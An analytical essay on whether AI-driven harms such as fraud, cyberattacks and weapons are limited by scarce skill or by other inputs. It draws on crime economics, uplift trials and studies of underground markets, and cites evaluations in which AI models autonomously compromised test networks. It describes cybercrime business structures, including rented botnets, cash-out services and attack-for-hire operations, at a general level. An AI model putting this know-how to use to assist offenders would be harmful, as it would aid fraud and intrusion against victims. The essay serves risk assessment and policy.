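# Which Harms Are Held Back by a Shortage of Skilled Labour, and Which by Something Else

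## What it means for a harm to be limited by skilled labour

Some of the work in crime and weapons-making requires people with rare training. If software can do part of that work, harms held back by a shortage of skilled people should increase. This is why people often worry that artificial intelligence will lead to more fraud, more computer break-ins and perhaps more weapons. But easier access to skill changes little where offenders lack something else, such as a way to spend stolen money.

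Two OpenAI models broke into a hardened test network without human help, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), an announcement from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues found that novices given AI in a working laboratory did not complete a full workflow significantly more often than those who had only the internet. The comparison is loose because the laboratory models were more than a year older and advised people, while the models in the network test did the work themselves. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that "skill" means different things in network intrusion and laboratory work.

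### The input that runs short

Economists describe production as combining inputs, and harm can be described the same way. A fraud needs someone to contact victims, someone to keep them talking, an account to receive the money and a way to avoid the police. The *binding constraint* on a harm is the input whose scarcity currently limits how much of it occurs, so more of that input would mean more harm.

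If a bakery's only oven is always full, a second baker, however gifted, adds no bread. A second oven does, until one baker cannot fill both and labour becomes the constraint. The same applies to crime. Extra skill does little where skill is plentiful, and where it is scarce, cheaper skill helps offenders only until they run short of something else. A harm may therefore grow much less than the fall in the price of expertise would suggest. Real cases are messier than the bakery because inputs can partly replace each other. An offender with money can hire expertise, and one with time can sometimes learn it.

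Murphy and Stone (2025) conclude in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that trained people are the scarce input for cyberattacks. In UK government figures that they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, a second check besides the password. Since disastrous break-ins are comparatively rare despite so many easy targets, Murphy and Stone think attackers are held back by a shortage of people with the right training, many of whom can earn a comfortable living in legal software jobs. They also cite research on a ransomware group (a gang that locks up victims' files and demands payment) that listed open roles requiring considerable knowledge.

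An employer's vacancies are decent evidence of a labour shortage. The glut of targets is weaker evidence, because it rules out a shortage of targets but doesn't show which other constraint limits attacks. One possibility is the threat of prosecution, which Murphy and Stone say probably deters attacks that would otherwise be profitable.

### Four things that go by the name of skill

*Expert labour* is work that only people with rare training or long practice can do. It draws on both explicit and tacit knowledge. *Explicit knowledge* can be written down and followed from the page. *Tacit knowledge*, a term from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is gained through practice or apprenticeship and is hard to put into words. For example, a baker who can tell by touch that dough is ready would struggle to write down how. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology,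 a safety professional describes gaining tacit knowledge on the job over nearly three decades. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, counts muscle memory and sense memory as part of it, and argues that laboratory workers get these from a mentor at their side.

Much of the work in crime is *routine labour*, which many people can do after brief instruction but which an operation needs in large amounts. An example is sending the same message to ten thousand strangers and answering everyone who replies. The fourth thing is the ability to organise people, which means finding them, dividing the work, paying them and keeping them quiet. An excellent programmer or chemist can be bad at this.

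Software can supply explicit knowledge outright. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on biology problems that people solve at a computer, and the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Software can also supply routine labour when the work is done at a keyboard and, increasingly, expert labour when the whole job is done on a computer. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a model carrying out attacks on vulnerable test networks, work that would take professionals days.

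Digital work was unusual even before AI, because copying a finished tool takes almost no effort. Murphy and Stone recount that the WannaCry attack of 2017, which spread from computer to computer and demanded ransoms, relied on a method that the US National Security Agency had known about for years and that hackers had leaked. The attackers could therefore use expert work they had not done themselves, whereas the manual skill of a surgeon or laboratory technician cannot be copied in this way.

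Software can only coach people in tacit knowledge, roughly as a telephone helpline coaches someone through a repair. How much this coaching achieves is less clear than it first seemed. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, described a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the lab, as one would expect if practised skill were the barrier. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts of the trial by Hong and colleagues and found that the models had often given novices wrong advice, including on steps that involved no handiwork, so some of what looked like missing know-how was bad information. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

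The boundary between explicit and tacit knowledge may be moving. Before the current wave of AI, Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Video is a plausible example, since both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. It is hard to say how far this erosion can go.

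Software can probably help least with organising people. It can draft a rota or a budget, but it cannot make an accomplice turn up or stay silent under questioning. However, AI might reduce the need for organisation, because someone whose software does the work of ten helpers no longer has to manage those helpers.

### Uplift, and what it is measured against

*Uplift* is the gain in what a person or group can do with AI, compared with what they could do using other available resources. A model that repeats what a quick search would find therefore gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Zhang and colleagues, like Hong and colleagues, compared people who had AI with people who had the internet.

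A model's own score does not measure uplift. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, noted that AISI had not measured how much the models could help a human attacker. It seems reasonable to infer that a person with no training would gain a great deal from a model that does the whole job alone, but this remains an inference. Even well-measured uplift is not enough to forecast harm, because the model may add to an input that offenders already had in plenty while a shortage of something else still limits the harm.

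### What else may be in short supply

Materials and equipment are the most obvious limits other than skill. Murphy and Stone say that a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory and a radiological one requires radioactive material, whereas somebody can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. Money is a broader limit, since it pays for equipment, wages and failed attempts. Crimes of profit also depend on *cash-out*, which means turning stolen or extorted value into money the offender can spend. If a gang already steals faster than it can cash out, better thieves won't increase its income.

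Another constraint is the risk of getting caught. Investigators have often identified hackers from human habits that show in their work, some suspects abroad are extradited, and governments put pressure on hackers at home to avoid diplomatic trouble. Murphy and Stone say these are all reasons why attacks have been rarer than the state of company defences would suggest. They expect AI to weaken the deterrent by making attackers harder to identify. If they are right, AI would act on two constraints at once, and a later rise in attacks would not by itself show which of the two had been holding attacks back.

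Trust is scarce among offenders because they cannot take a cheating partner to court. Willingness may be scarcer still, because many people who could do serious harm have no wish to. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, though it is highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. That judgement covers people who are already hostile and leaves open whether others would begin if the task were easier.

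Finally, a harm can reach *saturation*, the point at which more effort adds little harm because victims, attention or shared resources run out. If a thousand fraudsters are already writing to the same pensioners, the next thousand will mostly take victims from other fraudsters. Propaganda is limited in the same way, because readers have only so much time each day.

### Novices, practitioners, organised groups and states

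The scarce input depends on who is acting. Four classes of actor, in rising order of skill and resources, cover most cases. A *novice* has no relevant training. A *practitioner* has working skill and acts alone or with little help. An *organised group* has money and several people who divide the work. A *state* has specialists, laboratories and budgets that no organised group can match.

Official assessments make similar divisions. In January 2024 the NCSC called AI's effect on the cyber threat "uneven" and sorted attackers into three tiers. The top tier was highly capable states, the second was other capable states, organised crime groups and companies that sell to governments, and the third was less-skilled hackers-for-hire. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that, in the near term, only highly capable states had the investment, training data and expertise to exploit AI fully in advanced operations.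 It expected most other groups to use or adapt existing models.

Trial evidence hints at a different ordering at lower skill levels, where novices may gain more from AI than people with technical backgrounds. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at the research organisation RAND and commissioned by AISI. The trial set 157 people cybersecurity challenges and gave half of them AI. On the easiest of three complete simulated attacks, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, against 5 points for participants with technical backgrounds. Most of these estimates were statistically insignificant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. The models also dated from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what a novice could do with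 the best systems of late 2026.

The novices gained most on the opening questions, which is more informative than the totals. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skill and motivation to continue. If so, skill and willingness are not fully separate inputs, because a beginner who makes progress in the first hour is less likely to give up.

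The two findings are compatible because a beginner can gain the most relative to their starting point while a state gains the most from the technology in absolute terms. Suppose all four classes considered the same ransom attack. The novice would lack knowledge, and the practitioner would more likely lack time. An organised group might have plenty of both but worry about informers and moving the money. A state could probably carry out the attack at will, and if it refrained, it would do so for political reasons. Easier access to expertise would therefore matter a great deal to the novice but hardly affect the state's decision.

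### How often, and how bad

Different inputs may limit the number of incidents and the severity of the worst one. British reporting from November 2026 is almost entirely about the number. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, expected many more incidents because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at scale. Horne did not attribute the danger to new kinds of attack, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), it believed the attackers were using familiar weaknesses and had gained no new capability. Attackers might have carried out some of these attacks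 by hand if they had not had AI, so the total number of attacks could have risen by less than the number of AI-assisted ones.

Routine labour sometimes determines how often a harm occurs, and expert labour how severe it is, but the history that Murphy and Stone review fits this pattern poorly. In 2017 Chinese state hackers took records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. They used a flaw that had been public for two months, and the company took another 76 days to notice. The breach was so severe because of the data Equifax held and its slow response, more than any rare technique. The damage from an attack can also far exceed what the attackers earn. WannaCry caused over $4 billion in losses, while victims sent only about $250,000 to the attackers' address.

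Attacks with weapons capable of mass casualties are so rare that an observer learns very little from counting them. Total harm is the number of incidents multiplied by their average severity, so when a few incidents make up most of the total, a small change in the chance of the worst one can outweigh a large change in the count. If an AI system helped ten thousand novices commit petty fraud, the effect would soon appear in crime statistics, but if it slightly raised one capable group's chance of building a mass-casualty weapon, the effect might not appear in any statistic for years.

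## How to tell which input is scarce

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from putting the same time and resources into something else. Offenders can have the same motives as other people and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose. Becker wrote the number of offences as O = O(p, f, u), where p is the probability of conviction for each offence and f is the punishment. The variable u covers all other influences, including legal earnings, the returns from other crimes and willingness to break the law.

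Skill is only one influence here. More of it might raise the takings, shorten the work or lower p. Consider an invented fraud that brings in £1,000 and carries a 10% chance of conviction, which the offender regards as equal to losing £5,000. Ignoring attitudes to risk, the expected gain is 1,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = £500. If the fraud takes a week in which the same person could earn £600 legally, it isn't worth doing. If AI halves the time, the person gives up only £300 of wages, and the fraud becomes worthwhile. But at a 25% chance of conviction, the expected gain is −£250, and no saving of time could make the fraud worthwhile.

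Forecasting total crime this way requires knowing how many people are close to the point where an offence becomes worth committing. AI may also change legal earnings. Becker expected higher legal pay to reduce crime, so a programmer has less reason to offend if AI makes them more valuable to employers, and more reason if they lose their job to it.

Becker's theory takes the proceeds of a crime as given. How much more an offender can produce with extra skill depends on how skill combines with the other inputs, and the usual ways of modelling this produce very different results.

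### Fixed proportions

In the simplest model, no input can replace another, and output equals whatever the scarcest one allows. A fraud gang might have enough expert time for 100 frauds a month, enough routine labour for 60 and enough bank accounts for 40. It would complete min(100, 60, 40) = 40 frauds. Doubling the expert time would not change that. Doubling the accounts would raise output by only half, to 60, because routine labour would then be the scarcest input. An AI that supplied unlimited labour of both kinds, but no accounts, would leave output at 40.

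Even where a job needs every step in a set ratio, either people or software may be able to do each step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models legal businesses of this sort, in which a firm can give AI a run of adjacent steps to complete without a person in between. The gain depends on how many steps AI can do and how they cluster in the workflow. Giving AI a step that people do better can even be the cheapest option, because it keeps the run unbroken.

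Counting how many steps of a crime AI can perform could therefore be misleading. If AI can do five steps out of ten, a person hands over the work and collects it only once when the five are consecutive, but has to return after each one when they alternate with human steps. Crimes committed entirely at a keyboard probably allow longer runs of AI steps than crimes with physical steps in the middle, although Demirer and colleagues did not study crime.

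### Chains in which every step must work

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and the failure of one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, destroyed it. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around this kind of failure. Each of n tasks has a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives that task on average. In the plainest case q is just the chance that the worker gets the task right. Leaving out capital, and assuming as Kremer does that workers' mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

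P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

A group that must complete four steps might have a 5% chance of getting one right and a 90% chance of getting each of the others right. Its chance of success is then 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.036, or about one attempt in 27. If AI raises the chance of getting the weak step right to 90%, the chance of success becomes 0.9⁴ = 0.656, 18 times as high.

If the group has a second weak step, also at 0.05, its chance of success starts at 0.002, or about one in 500 attempts. Fixing one weak step again multiplies that chance by 18, but this only brings it to 0.036, so the group still nearly always fails. A headline reporting an eighteenfold uplift would be accurate both here and in the first case, where the group became likely to succeed.

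By the same arithmetic, capable groups may gain most in absolute terms, because improving one step helps more when the other steps are already reliable. This is also why Kremer finds that skilled workers end up in firms with other skilled workers. In the example, fixing one step adds 62 percentage points for the group that is good at everything else and about 3 points for the other group.

Kremer's assumptions need checking against each crime. Quantity cannot replace quality within a single chain, so two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one. But a producer can repeat the whole chain. If each attempt has a 3.6% chance of success, 20 independent attempts give a 52% chance of at least one success. Someone sending scam messages can accept these odds because a failure costs almost nothing. The odds matter much more when each failure costs money or alerts the police.

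The steps are also probably not independent when one beginner does them all, because the same inexperience causes mistakes throughout. An AI that improved the beginner's general competence might then fix both weak steps together, raising the chance of success from 0.002 to 0.656, a 324-fold increase. Whether AI helps with one weakness or several therefore matters at least as much as how much it helps with any one.

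The order of the steps also matters. In a version of the model where workers can spot a spoiled item and stop, Kremer shows that the most reliable people belong at the end, because a late mistake wastes all the earlier work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. An AI that helped mainly with planning would improve the earliest stage, where a mistake wastes the least work.

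### Labour as a share of the bill

Some criminal operations are more like ordinary businesses, in that they buy what they need and then sell or steal as much as their budget allows. If labour makes up a share s of their costs and becomes free, the same output costs 1 − s of what it did, so each pound produces 1/(1 − s) times as much. The gain is a factor of about 1.4 when s = 0.3 and 10 when s = 0.9.

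This figure is a ceiling only if the operation keeps using its inputs in the same proportions. A gang with free labour might use much more of it with each bank account or stolen address list, and so do better than the formula suggests. It would do worse if the other inputs became more expensive, or if it couldn't buy more of them.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output rises if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, while everything else stays fixed in amount. Output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace another, and is zero when inputs must be used in fixed proportions. At σ = 0.3, the value they use for the US economy, infinitely productive machines for a third of the economy would raise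 output by only 18%.

The table applies their formula to an operation whose labour becomes free. Where the other inputs are for sale, the gain includes a further factor of 1/(1 − s), because the operation can buy more of them with the money it used to spend on wages.

| Labour's share of costs | Other inputs | Gain with fixed proportions | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
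| 30% | For sale at constant prices | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 30% | Fixed in amount | None | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | For sale at constant prices | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 90% | Fixed in amount | None | 2.7 times | 10 times |

No one knows σ for any given crime, because the estimates come from the legal economy. If σ is 1 or more, the gain has no limit.

It is also easy to overstate s. Becker noted that if theft is a competitive industry, victims' losses roughly equal the thieves' total costs, including expected prison time and compensation for risk. Someone who collects stolen money in person may earn a high fee mainly for accepting the danger of arrest. That fee looks like a wage, but software that did the paperwork would not remove it. The calculation also applies only to existing operations. A novice who cannot complete the crime has no wage bill to cut,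 so Kremer's chain is a better guide to what they would gain.

### Choosing between the models

The same improvement in expert labour could thus produce no extra harm, 40% more, or 18 times as much. Bulk fraud probably resembles the business with a wage bill, at least while accounts and victims remain easy to find. A weapons project in which one bad step ruins the product is more like Kremer's chain. But it may also need a material with no substitute, and then fixed proportions apply to that material, whatever happens to the other inputs.

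In all the models, the remaining constraints matter more as the easier ones disappear. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines improved at the historical rate, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. Most growth came from bringing machines to new tasks. The estimate is rough, because it relies on a chatbot's assessment of which tasks firms had automated, and it falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. Still, it is a reason to watch for AI spreading to new steps of a crime, which may matter more than improvement at steps it already does well.

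Victims also depend on chains of inputs. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since damaging one link can do great harm. A hospital needs its records, power and staff at the same time, so an attacker who disables one of them can stop the whole hospital. A modest rise in successful attacks could therefore cause a disproportionate rise in damage.

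### How a criminal business grows

The models so far describe a single moment, but the scarce input often changes as a crime spreads. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) analyses cybercrime as entrepreneurship and follows it through six stages: the preconditions that let a crime start, the barriers to entry, the routes to scaling up, the bottlenecks that slow it, the reasons defenders are ineffective, and the saturation that finally stops it growing.

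A made-up example is a gang that runs fake online shops. The precondition is that people are used to paying strangers over the internet. To enter, the gang needs a convincing site and a way to take payment. It can scale up by copying the site under new names until it reaches a bottleneck, perhaps because payment companies close its accounts faster than it can open them. Defence is weak if each victim loses too little for any police force to investigate. Saturation occurs when shoppers become wary or rival gangs have taken most of the easy money.

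Easier access to expertise would mostly lower the barrier to entry here. More gangs would open shops, but many would soon fail if account closures were the bottleneck. The number of people attempting a crime can therefore rise much faster than the harm. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang et al.) describes something similar in the spam trade. The groups that sold counterfeit medicines took on hundreds or thousands of advertisers, who could join easily but had trouble finding customers. Most of them might bring in nothing, but this hardly mattered to the groups because they paid only commission on sales.

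Young criminal businesses have particular trouble getting money. In a post about their entrepreneurship paper on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers point out that a gang writing malicious software cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of profits. If so, cheaper labour could help most at the beginning, when there are no profits to reinvest. A reader replied that most legal businesses also started that way until about thirty years ago, and suspected that some states now act as investors.

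### Prices, wages and purchases

Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as prices, to tell which input is scarce. If offenders will pay a lot for an input, they presumably want more of it than they can easily get. If AI began to supply that input, its price should fall, and its share of their spending might fall too. Jones and Tonetti show that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3.0% now, despite an enormous increase in computing power.

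Prices in illicit markets are hard to interpret, however. Advertisements show only asking prices, and sellers have reason to exaggerate what they offer. Some cheat, so criminal forums appoint trusted reviewers to check the goods, as Thomas and colleagues describe. Wages are also hard to interpret, because they combine payment for skill with payment for danger. Becker showed that risky work pays more than safe work if the people doing it dislike risk, and less if they enjoy it. Early American data on serious crimes suggested to him that offenders, on balance, enjoyed risk. Low pay for hackers is therefore weak evidence that hacking skill is plentiful.

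What offenders buy from each other is often a better guide to scarcity than what they pay. Thomas and colleagues trace the business of a spammer selling imitation handbags on Twitter. The spammer needs few of the skills the scheme requires, because other people supply the fake accounts, solve the puzzles meant to keep out automated programs, host the website, process the cards and ship the bags. If a reliable supplier sells a service at a modest price, the skill behind it is fairly plentiful. Offenders are more likely to be held back by whatever nobody sells, or sells only to trusted friends.

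Coercion is more direct evidence of a shortage. A gang that confines people and forces them to write to fraud victims evidently wants more routine labour than it can hire at the wage it is willing to pay. But it may use force just to save on wages, in a place where plenty of people would do the work for a decent salary.

Market evidence covers only offenders who use the market. Thomas and colleagues warn that researchers cannot see cautious criminals who avoid forums, or groups that do everything themselves. These may well be the more capable offenders. Police infiltration has also made some forums more closed, which hides more of the trade. A researcher who relies on open markets will probably overestimate how easily offenders can buy skill.

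Victims' accounts have the opposite bias and tend to overstate the skill involved. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that almost every cybercrime is reported as sophisticated, and explain how incentives lead people to misrepresent very ordinary events in this way. A company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the thieves were highly skilled, and a firm selling security products benefits when attackers seem formidable. Collier and Clayton think this picture has distorted criminology and security policy. It would also inflate estimates of what AI can add. When forum records and victims' reports both indicate that a crime needs rare skill, the evidence is stronger than either source alone, since their errors should run in different directions.

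### Takedowns and failed attempts

When police arrest a supplier or close a service, they remove one input and leave most others in place. If the crime returns to its old level within weeks, offenders had substitutes, but if it stays down, the input was hard to replace. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend attacking inputs that are hard to replace, and campaigns against payment services have taken this approach.

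A lasting fall shows that offenders needed the input, but it doesn't show that more of the input would have meant more crime. The gang described earlier has expert time for 100 frauds, routine labour for 60 and accounts for 40, so it commits 40, and doubling its expert time would not add any. If arrests cut its expert time to 50, output stays at 40. If they cut it to 20, output halves, and an observer might wrongly conclude that expertise had been the constraint all along. A small cut that reduces output by about the same proportion is stronger evidence that the input was scarce.

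Takedowns also frighten offenders. An arrest raises the perceived chance of conviction (Becker's p) for everyone in the trade, so a fall in crime may reflect fear more than the loss of the service. The fall may also look larger than it is because some offenders have moved to places that researchers do not watch. Police choose targets they can reach, and these are unlikely to be typical.

Failed attempts can show where a project broke down, and for very rare harms they may be nearly all the evidence there is. But an attempt that fails early provides no evidence about the later steps. Suppose a project has two steps that each succeed only 5% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, about 95 would end at the first of these, leaving at most about five from which to learn about the second. The record would seem to show one great obstacle instead of two, which would make help with the first look much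 more dangerous than it was.

Small samples are a further problem. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures and no successes are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. The known failures are also unrepresentative, because they come largely from arrests, trials and official inquiries, which leave out people who gave up or succeeded unnoticed. Offenders who get caught are presumably less competent on average than those who do not, so studying them tends to make skill look scarcer than it is.

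### Controlled trials

Randomised trials avoid many of these difficulties. Researchers randomly choose which participants get AI, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the AI. Trials isolate the effect of skill better than any other kind of evidence. They can also measure steps separately, as Kremer's formula requires.

But unlike offenders, volunteers in a laboratory trial or a hacking exercise have no fear of prison, and the organisers give them a workplace, equipment and a clear task. The volunteers therefore have many of the inputs that may be scarce outside the trial.

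Using volunteers could bias a trial's result in either direction. A committed offender might persist for months where a volunteer stops after an afternoon, in which case the trial would underestimate what AI makes possible. But volunteers may also be better educated than many offenders and more comfortable with the software, which would make the trial overestimate it. In the RAND trial, part of AI's benefit may have been that it motivated participants to continue, and motivation is probably where volunteers and criminals differ most.

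Trials of complete tasks can also easily miss changes that would matter. If AI doubled the success rate of the weak step in the four-step project from 0.05 to 0.1, the chance of finishing would also double, from 0.036 to 0.072. In a trial with 75 people in each group, about three would finish without AI and five or six with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. So when Hong and colleagues found no significant improvement across a whole laboratory workflow, they did not rule out a real one. Scores on individual steps show such changes more clearly, but turning them into a forecast means multiplying them by the chances of success at all the steps the trial left out, including those that no ethical trial could test.

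## Everyday cybercrime: rented tools and routine work

Most cybercrime is small and repetitive. Offenders steal passwords, set up fake shops or knock websites offline, and they repeat whatever works against as many people as they can reach. They advertise and discuss much of this on forums that anyone can join, so researchers can see what offenders buy from each other and what they complain about lacking.

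### From craft to service

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, trace the trade back to the 1980s, when a few fairly skilled people met on electronic bulletin boards, built their own tools and broke into company and government networks, often with surprising success. The web brought in many more people during the 1990s. Beginners mostly used tools others had written, with little idea of how they worked, and because the tools were awkward, a market grew for help setting them up. Sellers then found they could earn more by renting out a tool with the help included. This is *cybercrime-as-a-service*, the sale or rental of criminal tools and support to customers who could not build the tools themselves.

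Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, give the example of a program for stealing bank log-ins. After it leaked, anyone could get it for free, but many people found it too hard to use, so others made money by configuring and maintaining it for them. Botnets, networks of infected computers under an offender's control, followed a similar course. People who wanted a botnet used to have to build it themselves. Now a few full-time providers maintain botnets and rent them out, for example to customers who want to flood a website with traffic until it fails.

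### Which jobs need an expert

Hardly any criminals discover new kinds of attack. Academics, security companies and state agencies make nearly all such discoveries, according to Collier and Clayton, and criminals never use most of them at any scale. Breaking into a company's network takes professional skill, including tacit knowledge, although intruders nearly always exploit known weaknesses. Some groups specialise in gaining this initial access and leave the rest of the crime to others.

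Tool makers need less expertise than one might expect. They rarely write code from scratch, and their kits for building fake log-in pages have barely changed in 15 years. They put much of their ingenuity into advertising their products and making them easy to use. The people who run servers, forums and botnets often work by trial and error, without knowing why a fix works. Few of them can automate their routine tasks, and those who can have a huge advantage over their rivals. Customer support and administration require more patience than training.

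The buyers, whom Collier and Clayton call entrepreneurs, do most of the direct, serious harm. They combine rented services into a scheme and run it as a business. A gang may include one or two technical people, but its success rarely depends on their skill.

Because finished tools are easy to copy, a few experts can support many offenders. Suppose a programmer writes a tool that a thousand fraudsters rent. A second programmer with a similar tool gives them another supplier and perhaps a lower price, but probably adds few frauds. An extra expert matters much more when nobody has built a usable tool for a crime. Collier and Clayton point to cases in which one person released code on a forum, allowing many people who could never have written it to commit a lucrative crime.

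Police, judges and victims often credit people who buy cybercrime tools with the skill of the experts who make them. In April 2020 a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire copied a gift-voucher company's website, bought search adverts to attract visitors and took £6,000 in a week. Investigators later found that he had 197 payment accounts, which had received £323,000 in total. The police and the judge called the fraud sophisticated, but Collier and Clayton consider it run-of-the-mill, because copying a website is fairly trivial and honest companies buy search adverts every day. In 2015 teenagers took customers' details from the internet provider TalkTalk using a method older than they were. The company described them as "very smart", but the regulator fined it a record £400,000 for neglecting basic precautions.

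A few chosen cases cannot show how common the mislabelling is, and Collier and Clayton accept that some attacks are sophisticated. They also cite figures from American courts, which judged 2.9% of frauds sophisticated in 2005 and 11.7% in 2013. The legal scholars behind those figures attribute the rise to a falling standard, because technology had made once-difficult methods easy.

### What strangers will sell

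If offenders can buy every part of a crime, skill should hardly limit them. In *Plug and Prey?*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) tested how much of cybercrime can be bought this way. They reasoned that anonymous online markets suit commodities, meaning goods so standardised that one seller's version is as good as another's. A buyer who needs something made to order has to trust the seller, and will look for a partner in a closed group instead. The goods on open sale to strangers should therefore show which parts of cybercrime have become commodities.

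The researchers collected listings from eight such markets between 2011 and 2017. After excluding drugs and most other unrelated goods, they had about 44,000 listings and 564,000 transactions. They estimated sales from buyers' feedback, which gives a minimum because some buyers leave none. They then sorted the goods that offenders would use in a criminal business into ten categories.

| What was for sale | Listings | Revenue, 2011–2017 | Median price |
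|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out, including stolen card and account details | 12,125 | $7,864,000 | $14.85 |
| Websites, hacked servers and private connections | 664 | $286,000 | $8.72 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | $97,000 | $7.34 |
| Phone numbers and hacked phone accounts | 261 | $75,000 | $9.90 |
| Malicious software, general | 310 | $58,000 | $5.45 |
| Botnets and related services | 125 | $47,000 | $14.73 |
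| Code that exploits a software flaw | 115 | $18,000 | $5.26 |
| Software for controlling a victim's computer | 105 | $16,000 | $5.41 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | $13,000 | $5.70 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,000 | $16.40 |

Cash-out brought in about 93% of the money, while the other nine categories together earned roughly $610,000 in six years. The researchers found no offers for three further components, including customer support, even when they searched by keyword. Many of the goods on sale also met only a narrow part of offenders' needs. Retail goods, such as fake identity papers and a few stolen streaming accounts, earned nearly $7 million, almost as much as everything sold to criminal businesses.

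van Wegberg and colleagues conclude that commoditisation is "spottier" than people had assumed. They point out that ransomware reportedly brought in over $1 billion in 2016, while the whole trade in criminal business goods on these markets came to about $2 million that year. If newcomers could assemble a ransomware business from purchased parts, profits of that size should have drawn them in, and sales of the parts should have risen much faster than they did. Some critical part must therefore have been hard to buy.

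The low revenue has other possible explanations, however. A program that costs $5 and lasts for years can support a great deal of crime without producing much revenue, and offenders can get many older tools free. Some goods also sell better elsewhere. Rare and valuable exploits change hands privately, and services sold by subscription don't suit these markets. Prices are more informative than revenue, because a seller who asks $5 for malicious software is not charging for rare expertise. A shortage of basic tools therefore probably didn't keep newcomers out of ransomware. They may have lacked trusted partners or the skill to use the tools inside a company's network.

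### Keeping the servers running

Attack-for-hire services, which knock websites offline for a fee, need people to run them. Collier and colleagues held eleven interview sessions with people who operated these services and compared their answers with posts from forums and chat channels. The interviewees spent most of their time on tedious support and maintenance. They answered complaints, dealt with servers that had stopped working and replaced accounts that hosting or payment companies had closed.

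This work is routine, and the people doing it get little respect from other hackers because customers notice it only when something breaks. Some liked the job at first because they could do it while playing video games. But one provider "lost all motivation" after almost a year and left. Collier and colleagues think such boredom is an overlooked reason people give up crime.

The work is also concentrated among a few providers. Services that stay online attract customers from those that don't, and newcomers find it easier to resell a large provider's capacity than to maintain their own. One interviewee got 70% of his attack capacity from other sites. Another believed that if his service went down, more resellers would suffer than he could count on his fingers and toes. A takedown can therefore affect many services at once. Even when the services return, the takedown has added to the dullest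 part of running them, so Collier and colleagues suspect that takedowns work better than their critics believe.

The interviews covered one type of service, in English, and an established ransomware gang may be quite different. Within that limit, they suggest that AI could matter even if it doesn't invent attacks. Providers lacked the skill to automate their chores, so a model that could write the scripts, or do the chores itself, would relieve a shortage of patient labour.

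### What offenders did with AI

Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of this in an archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They searched for AI-related keywords, which appeared in 808,526 discussion threads, and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics identified by a statistical model. A language model selected the other 2,603 as relevant to coding with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

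About a fifth of the threads chosen by the language model were irrelevant, and the rest were mostly long conversations about programming. The random and topic-based samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common, so reading only the model's choices would have given the false impression that programming was the main use. After releasing the study in March 2026, the researchers extended the data to 10 July and read another 575 threads.

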